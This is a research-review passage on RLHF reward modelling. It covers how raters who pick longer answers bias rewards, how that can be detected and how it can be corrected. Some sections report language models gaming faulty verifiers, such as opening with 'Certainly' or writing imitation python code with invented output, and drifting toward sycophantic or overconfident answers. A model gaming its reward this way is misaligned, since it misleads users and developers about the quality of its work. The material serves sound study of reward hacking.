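⇒ average reward of long responses > average reward of short ones

⇒ long responses become more common

In the earlier mixture of careful raters and length raters, length added 0.92 to the reward. If long and short responses are equally good and λ is 0.5, training would raise a 50% share of long responses to 86%, and a 2% share to 11%. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the model originally writes both kinds equally often, so the share rises less if the model rarely wrote long responses before training.

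Raters who guess would not change the share in this example, because they add nothing to the reward for length. If guessing halved every margin exactly, a developer could restore the intended behaviour by halving λ, but no setting of λ can separate a reward for length from a reward for quality.

Stronger training can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that all short responses have a reward of 0, while 99% of long responses have a reward of −0.5 and the other 1% have a reward of 5. Long responses have a lower average reward, −0.445. If half of the model's responses are long at first, weaker training (λ = 10) lowers that share to 49%, but stronger training (λ = 1) raises it to 68% because it gives much more weight to the few very high rewards. A developer who checked only the average reward, or only the early stages of training, would expect the model to write fewer long responses.

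Best-of-N selection works similarly but uses only the order of the rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies a response's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change which response is selected, so noise harms best-of-N only by changing the order, as it did in Wu's experiment.

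Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses received the higher average reward. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling produced more agreement with the mistake on those prompts and more correction on the rest.

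This supports the link between reward and behaviour but does not show why the rewards favoured agreement. Raters may have been careless and failed to check the facts, but they may instead have shared the user's misconception or preferred a supportive tone.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors during this later stage of training uses verifiers, which are programs that check each answer and can replace the reward model for tasks such as arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword. A language model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

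Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using verifiers with deliberate faults.

| Verifier's fault | Correct answers, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
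| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random acceptance halves the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one but leaves the right answer ahead. With the "Certainly" fault, the models learned to open with that word and still worked through the sum. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer favoured better arithmetic. With "python", the models wrote imitation computer code and invented its output. The damage therefore depended on both the cue and the kind of response that came with it.

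Systematic errors were not always harmful. When a verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and finished almost as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier. When a verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain range of lengths, the main effect was slower training, because the models struggled to hit that range. This is only slightly reassuring about raters who judge by length, since writing a longer answer is easier than writing one of a precise length.

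Egashira and colleagues also made the verifier accept wrong answers containing "python" only half of the time. The models no longer exploited the fault, and training went almost normally. Right answers still earned the full reward every time there, while wrong ones containing "python" earned half on average. A shortcut that raters use for only some of their choices can still do harm if it makes a bad response earn more than a good one. In the earlier mixture, raters chose by length only 40% of the time, yet a poor long response earned 0.92 and a good short one 0.75.

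## Telling a shortcut from a strong preference, and correcting for it

A developer who suspects that raters are picking the longer answer as a shortcut cannot confirm it from the fitted rewards, because raters who really prefer long answers can make the same choices. The developer has to test the raters instead. Most of the usual tests catch raters who guess, but a rater who follows a rule about the text, such as picking the longer answer, passes nearly all of them.

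### Checks that a length rater passes

Developers can show a rater the same pair twice, swap the positions of the two responses, compare raters with one another, or include gold questions, which are pairs whose better response they already know. The table shows the expected results for the three hypothetical raters and for a fourth whose rule is to pick the response on the left. The fourth rater departs from this rule in 2% of choices, the same rate at which the length rater departs from theirs.

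| Check | Careful | Guessing | Picks the left one | Picks the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when a pair recurs | 62.5% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Same choice when it recurs with sides swapped | 62.5% | 50% | 4% | 96% |
| Agreement with a similar rater, sides random | 62.5% | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| Gold questions, longer is better in 80% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 78.8% |
| Gold questions, shorter is always better | 75% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

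Swapping the positions of the two responses identifies only raters who always pick the left one. Agreement between raters is misleading here, because raters who use the same shortcut agree with each other. Removing the raters who disagree most with the others could therefore remove the careful ones.

Gold questions measure accuracy, but the length rater can still outscore the careful rater on them. If the better response is longer in 80% of the questions, the length rater scores 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 78.8%. In general, the length rater scores 0.02 + 0.96q, where q is the share of gold questions whose better response is longer, and overtakes the careful rater once q passes 76%. A developer could easily reach that share by accident, since pairing a full answer with a thin one is a simple way to make a question with a known winner. In the lawyers' study by Yang and colleagues, the winner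 was longer in 99.3% of pairs.

Attention checks, such as a pair with one gibberish response or an instruction to click on a particular side, are even easier, because raters can pass them with a quick glance.

Some projects also use consistency to decide which data to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and nobody answered "about the same", that rate would match people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. Choices marked "slightly better" were less repeatable, so the paper tested its models only on those marked "much better". This is a sensible way to remove wavering, but it would keep the choices of someone who judged by length and always clicked "much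 better".

### Consistency as a sign of a real preference

Ghafouri and colleagues make the fullest case for asking whether raters' answers are preferences at all. They sort answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to answer.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ next time.
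- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or its execution, such as a confusing scale or a rater who did not read.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may still waver.

They would exclude or downweight the first kind, ask better questions to avoid the second, fix the task or screen raters to avoid the third, and train on the fourth. They tell these kinds apart mainly by checking for consistency. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded or the order changes, and it should fit the person's answers to related questions.

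They first tested this on PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

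| Kind of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

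The researchers assigned these labels by judgement, reasoning, for example, that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so their labels don't show how many consistent scores were genuine.

The claim that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs needs more caution, because it fits poorly with the overall rate of 19.9%. An appendix gives a similar rate, 54.9%, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM has about 8,000 opening messages with up to four answers each, so pairing different answers to the same message would produce roughly as many pairs as that pool contains. If the pool consists mostly of such pairs, much of the "inconsistency" is people rightly giving different answers different scores.

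The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They rated prompts rather than responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about how people choose between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts, which 100 people had rated. In three of the pairs, only the wording differed, yet 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but 7.9% of the 392 pairs of ratings scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other.

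They then measured each person's consistency within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by dividing the variance of the person's scores in that theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. A low ratio counts as evidence of a valid preference. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, so random scatter around a shared opinion can't fully explain the inconsistency.

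To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and 18.6% is close to the two counts combined. Even 11% is a substantial change for a safety rule, but it shows only that the two groups disagree. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

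A rater who takes a shortcut can also get a better ratio than one who reads each prompt. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about privacy, from harmless to dangerous. One person reads them and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another sees that they all concern privacy and gives each a 90. The second person's scores have no variance within the theme, so their ratio is zero, the best possible value. The first person's ratio could be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

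The length rater would do just as well on their tests for pairwise choices. This rater would be 96% consistent on repeats and swapped sides, and on reworded prompts too if the responses kept their lengths. They suggest, among other things, multiplying each rater's influence on training by a reliability score. In the earlier mixture of 60% careful choices and 40% choices by length, weights of 0.625 for the careful choices and 0.96 for the choices by length would raise the length raters' share of the influence from 40% to just over half. When the better response is shorter, the margin would move from −0.17 to −0.49, further in the wrong direction.

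Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is "necessary but not sufficient", because a rater who always misreads a criterion in the same way passes every consistency test. They suggest interviewing raters and checking whether different groups understand the criteria differently. Both methods could miss a rater who judges by length, because that rater may sincerely believe they judged helpfulness, and the shortcut may be common to every group.

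Their reply to the suggestion that raters were simply inattentive has the same limit. They point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. This is evidence that inattention does not explain all inconsistency, but it does not bear on inattentive people who answer consistently.

### Screening for careless people

Survey researchers have many ways to flag careless respondents, and some have tested these methods by telling randomly chosen people to be careless. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) had 357 Swiss conscripts watch a video of an officer candidate and rate his personality on 60 items. A third answered carefully, a third were careless throughout, and a third were careless for the last 20 items. The careless groups were told to finish fast without getting caught.

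The table compares detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen careless person scores as more careless than a randomly chosen careful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Bogus items are statements such as "I have never brushed my teeth".

| Detector | Careless throughout | Careless for the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between halves of each scale | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Average response time | 0.87 | 0.68 |
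| Bogus items | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Longest run of identical answers | 0.64 | No better than chance |

With the cut-off set to wrongly flag only 5% of careful respondents, bogus items caught 47% of those who were careless throughout, and all the indirect detectors combined caught 73%. If a tenth of respondents were careless, about 62% of those flagged by the combined method would be careless.

A German online experiment had much worse results. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, trained a machine-learning model on people's answers and response times. In test samples with 162 careful and 18 careless people, the model correctly flagged about 11 of the careless people but also flagged about 47 of the careful ones, so 81% of its flags were wrong.

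Their simulations are more relevant to shortcuts. A standard test for unusual answers detected every simulated person who answered at random, but only 3% of those who repeated a fixed pattern such as 1-2-3-1-2-3. A consistency test detected 49% of the random group and 10% of the pattern group. The machine-learning model detected 93% of the pattern group, but it was trained on labelled examples of that pattern. A developer usually has no labelled examples of raters who choose responses by length.

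The consistency detectors also depend on the design of the questionnaire. Half of the conscripts' items were reverse-coded, so people who answered by habit contradicted themselves. If pairwise comparisons include no equivalent, a consistency detector would score the rater who chooses by length as the most careful on the project.

Researchers interpret response time in opposite ways. Survey researchers treat a fast answer as a sign of carelessness. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether it indicates a strong preference, following the economists' principle that people decide faster when one option is much better. By that principle, a rater who picks the longer response in two seconds would have a very strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the signal was weak and came largely from text length, since longer texts take longer to read and raters tend to have slightly weaker preferences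 between them. They therefore compared times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length.

Screening for carelessness needs the same adjustment for length, because twenty seconds is enough to read two 30-word answers but far too little for two 600-word ones. Comparing raters only with themselves would miss anyone who always rushes, and comparing them with the group fails if most people rush. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, count someone as rushing only if they are faster than the most common pace. A rater who passes one check may still fail another, because signs of satisficing don't always occur together. In a survey of nearly 21,000 Lithuanian students, Barge and Gehlbach found that 61% showed at least one sign, such as rushing or skipping questions, but only 13% showed two or more.

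Keeping a suspiciously fast rater can be reasonable. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, removing the fast professional reader changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. However, if most raters shared a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, removing one of them would also change little, so this test could miss it.

Tracking what people read is more direct. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses and had 300 people reveal it by moving the mouse over it. People lingered on only 55% of the words in the responses, though words like "the" can be read without lingering. They skipped more towards the end of a response, especially if they went on to reject it, which suggests that many had decided before they finished reading.

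Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much as pairs who disagreed (58% of the words versus 57%). The researchers take this as a sign that skimming need not harm quality. But people who skim and then choose by the same cue would also agree, so the result does not rule out a shared shortcut. Length could be such a cue, since blurring the text does not hide which response is longer. The method can catch raters who read almost nothing, and the researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people read under 10% of the words. However, it cannot confirm that people who read the text based their choice on it.

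### Tests aimed at the cue

A developer can test whether a rater follows length by using reversed pairs, in which the better response is shorter. If passing requires at least two correct answers on five reversed gold questions, a careful rater would pass 98% of the time and the length rater 0.4% of the time.

A rater who uses the shortcut for only 40% of choices is harder to catch and would pass that test about three times in four. Comparing each rater's accuracy on the two kinds of gold question works better. This rater is right 84% of the time when the better response is longer and 46% when it is shorter, while the careful rater scores 75% on both. With 20 questions of each kind, that 38-point gap is nearly three times its standard error.

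The difficulty is knowing which response is better. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) solved this for tests of reward models by using school maths problems, which have a right answer. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a padded right answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that scores only correctness should rate each right answer above the wrong one equally often. A developer could adapt the idea for human raters by padding the wrong answer. But a rater who checks sums carefully may still choose by length when comparing legal advice, so the developer would also need reversed pairs on harder subjects, written or checked by experts.

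Developers can also look for a shortcut in ordinary choices by testing how well length alone predicts each rater's choices. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, the careful rater picks it 60% of the time, the part-time length rater 75% and the full-time length rater 98%. The gap between 60% and 75% reaches twice its standard error after about 40 choices. Picking the longer response often justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a rater is using a shortcut, because longer responses may be better more often on the topics that rater sees.

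Six conversations are too few for such a profile. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed in how much weight they gave length, but the estimates for individuals were very poor. The researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights on 12 text features, including length, from each half. The correlation between the two estimates averaged only 0.02 across the features. Adding personal weights did not improve predictions of which answers people would prefer. Paid raters who make hundreds of comparisons would supply far more data.

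A third test is whether a rater relies more on length when rushed or tired. In a simple version of the model,

log-odds of choosing the longer response = quality difference + (b + c × hurry) × length difference

where the quality difference is how much better the longer response is, and hurry is 1 for rushed choices and 0 for the rest. Suppose that quality differences average out and the length difference is one unit. If a rater picks the longer response in 60% of unhurried choices and 90% of hurried ones, b is 0.41 and c is 1.79. A shortcut that people use to save effort should have a positive c. Replacing hurry with the time since the last break would test for fatigue.

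A positive c in ordinary records could mislead, because a rater who strongly prefers long answers may decide quickly whenever one answer is much longer than the other. The developer can avoid this problem by assigning the conditions at random, for example by giving some raters half as many pairs per hour for the same pay. If the weight on length falls when raters have more time, some of that weight came from haste.

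### A rater who really likes long answers

A rater who reads everything might pick the longer response 98% of the time because they value detail. On ordinary pairs, this rater's choices are identical to the length rater's. Keeping both raters' choices would add a false preference, but deleting both would also remove a real one. Their choices should differ when the developer changes the task. The entries below are predictions, not results.

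| Change | Reads and likes detail | Chooses by length |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the longer response with repetition | Often switches to the shorter one | Still picks the longer one |
| Put a serious error in the middle of the longer response | Usually switches | Still picks the longer one |
| Make the longer response longer still, with useful detail | Preference grows, up to a point | No change |
| Show one paragraph at a time, hiding the total length | Preference remains | Loses the easy cue |
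| Allow more time and pay for accuracy | Little change | Picks it less often, if the shortcut was deliberate |

The error should go in the middle of the response because de Langis and colleagues found that even people who read most of a response often skip the end. Its seriousness should also vary, since a reader who loves detail may forgive a misspelt name but not a fatal drug dose, while a rater who judges by length will notice neither.

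No single row is enough to tell a shortcut from a strong preference. Some people may like long answers even when they are padded, perhaps because length suggests that someone took trouble over them. In the first row, they would look like raters using length as a shortcut, even though they were reporting a real preference. Whether the developer should train on that preference depends on what the product is for, which no test of the rater can determine.

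People's written comments can help tell a shortcut from a strong preference. Chen and colleagues compared the comments PRISM participants wrote with the weight they gave length in other conversations. The estimate implies a weight 6.16 points lower for someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations than for someone who never asked, which is enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. Counting only earlier conversations reduces the difference to 3.50 points. So at least some of the weight on length reflects a preference people know they have.

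General questions were less informative. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, but the relative importance they gave these qualities did not predict how they weighted length. A developer who wants to know whether a rater likes long answers should ask about length specifically, before the rater has any choices to justify. The answer can support an interpretation but not prove it, since a rater who uses length as a shortcut can also say that they like detail.

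### Changing how raters work

The simplest way to stop raters choosing by length is to show them pairs of equal length, though they may then turn to another cue, such as formatting or a confident tone. Equal lengths also prevent the reward model from learning how much weight to give length. The term for length is zero in every comparison, so any weight, positive or negative, fits the choices equally well. Some other feature of training then determines the weight, and the model applies it to every long answer it later scores.

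That danger seems real. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard reward model, even though its training data contained no explicit preference for length. Matched pairs are therefore safer when the data also include some pairs with the same content at two lengths, which show how length alone affects raters' choices.

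Shorter sessions should help only raters who turn to shortcuts as they tire, and the evidence that people do so is mixed. If a project pays raters for a 10-minute break in every hour, each comparison costs a fifth more. The project could first try the breaks on a random half of its raters to see whether the learned reward's weight on length falls enough to justify the cost.

Making raters engage with the content may be a better use of effort. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters marked the good and bad passages, which took little extra time. An AI model then rewrote the bad ones, giving an average of 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one. Raters can still mark passages carelessly, but their marks can be checked. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response to catch raters who had not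 read it.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic programme of hidden repeats adds 5% to 10% to the cost of a labelling project. In their example, 500 extra judgements at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the careful rater's 62.5% from the guesser's 50%. The same $250 would buy 500 judgements on reversed pairs, which could expose shortcuts, though someone would also have to write the pairs.

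### Modelling the shortcut

A developer who already has the data can try to model the shortcut. A latent-class model assumes that raters belong to a few hidden types and estimates each person's type from their choices. Suppose 60% of raters are careful and 40% choose by length, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. A new rater picks the longer response in nine of ten pairs. A careful rater would produce that exact sequence with probability 0.5¹⁰, and a length rater would with probability 0.98⁹ × 0.02. Combining these with the 60–40 split gives a 92% chance that this rater chooses by length. If the model sorted everyone correctly, the developer could fit the reward to the careful raters alone and recover their margin of 1.10.

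However, the model sorts people only by their choices, so it would put the reader who likes detail in the same class as the length rater. It also doesn't show which class to trust, and if most raters use the shortcut, the larger class is the wrong one. Reversed gold questions can identify the careful class, and response times may help separate readers from skimmers. Schroeders and colleagues cite survey models that combine answers and response times in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that models with separate settings for each rater could represent many kinds of inconsistency, but argue that someone still has to decide what each kind means, because an absent preference and a badly worded question need different treatment.

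Another approach leaves the raters' choices alone and subtracts something for length from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested the plainest version while training a small language model:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ set to 4 or 8, the responses became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its multiple-choice scores held steady. Neither problem appeared when λ was zero. The authors explain that when a model can no longer earn reward by writing more, training shifts it toward another feature that the reward model scores highly, in this case confident wording.

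Some corrections are more selective. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from causal regularisation than from a plain length penalty. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations on padded and concise versions of the same correct answers. They took the average difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test.

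They also found that corrections can go too far. The developers of some recent reward models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and these models scored short wrong answers higher than long correct ones. A developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed this.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses may not be enough either, because training changes the responses the language model writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published works on correcting biases and finds that none reports the evidence needed to show that the correction succeeded. It recommends using the corrected reward to train the language model or select responses, then checking whether the resulting responses are correct and whether they have become more confident or sycophantic.

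Even a correction that works as designed can remove a real preference. In the earlier mixture, the reward model gave 0.75 points for quality and 0.92 for length. Suppose instead that half of the 0.92 came from readers who like detail. With those 0.46 points, people who had read two equally accurate answers would pick the longer one 61% of the time. Subtracting the full 0.92 would make the reward model score the two answers equally. The weight on quality would also stay at 0.75, below the 1.10 that careful raters alone would give, because subtracting a reward for length does not restore the judgements that the shortcut replaced.

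*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own correction, acknowledges this risk, noting that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore not be zero. The right amount to subtract is the part of the weight that disappears when raters have time to read and reason to care, and a developer can estimate it only by running that experiment. A single correction for everyone would still be a compromise, since some PRISM participants asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones.
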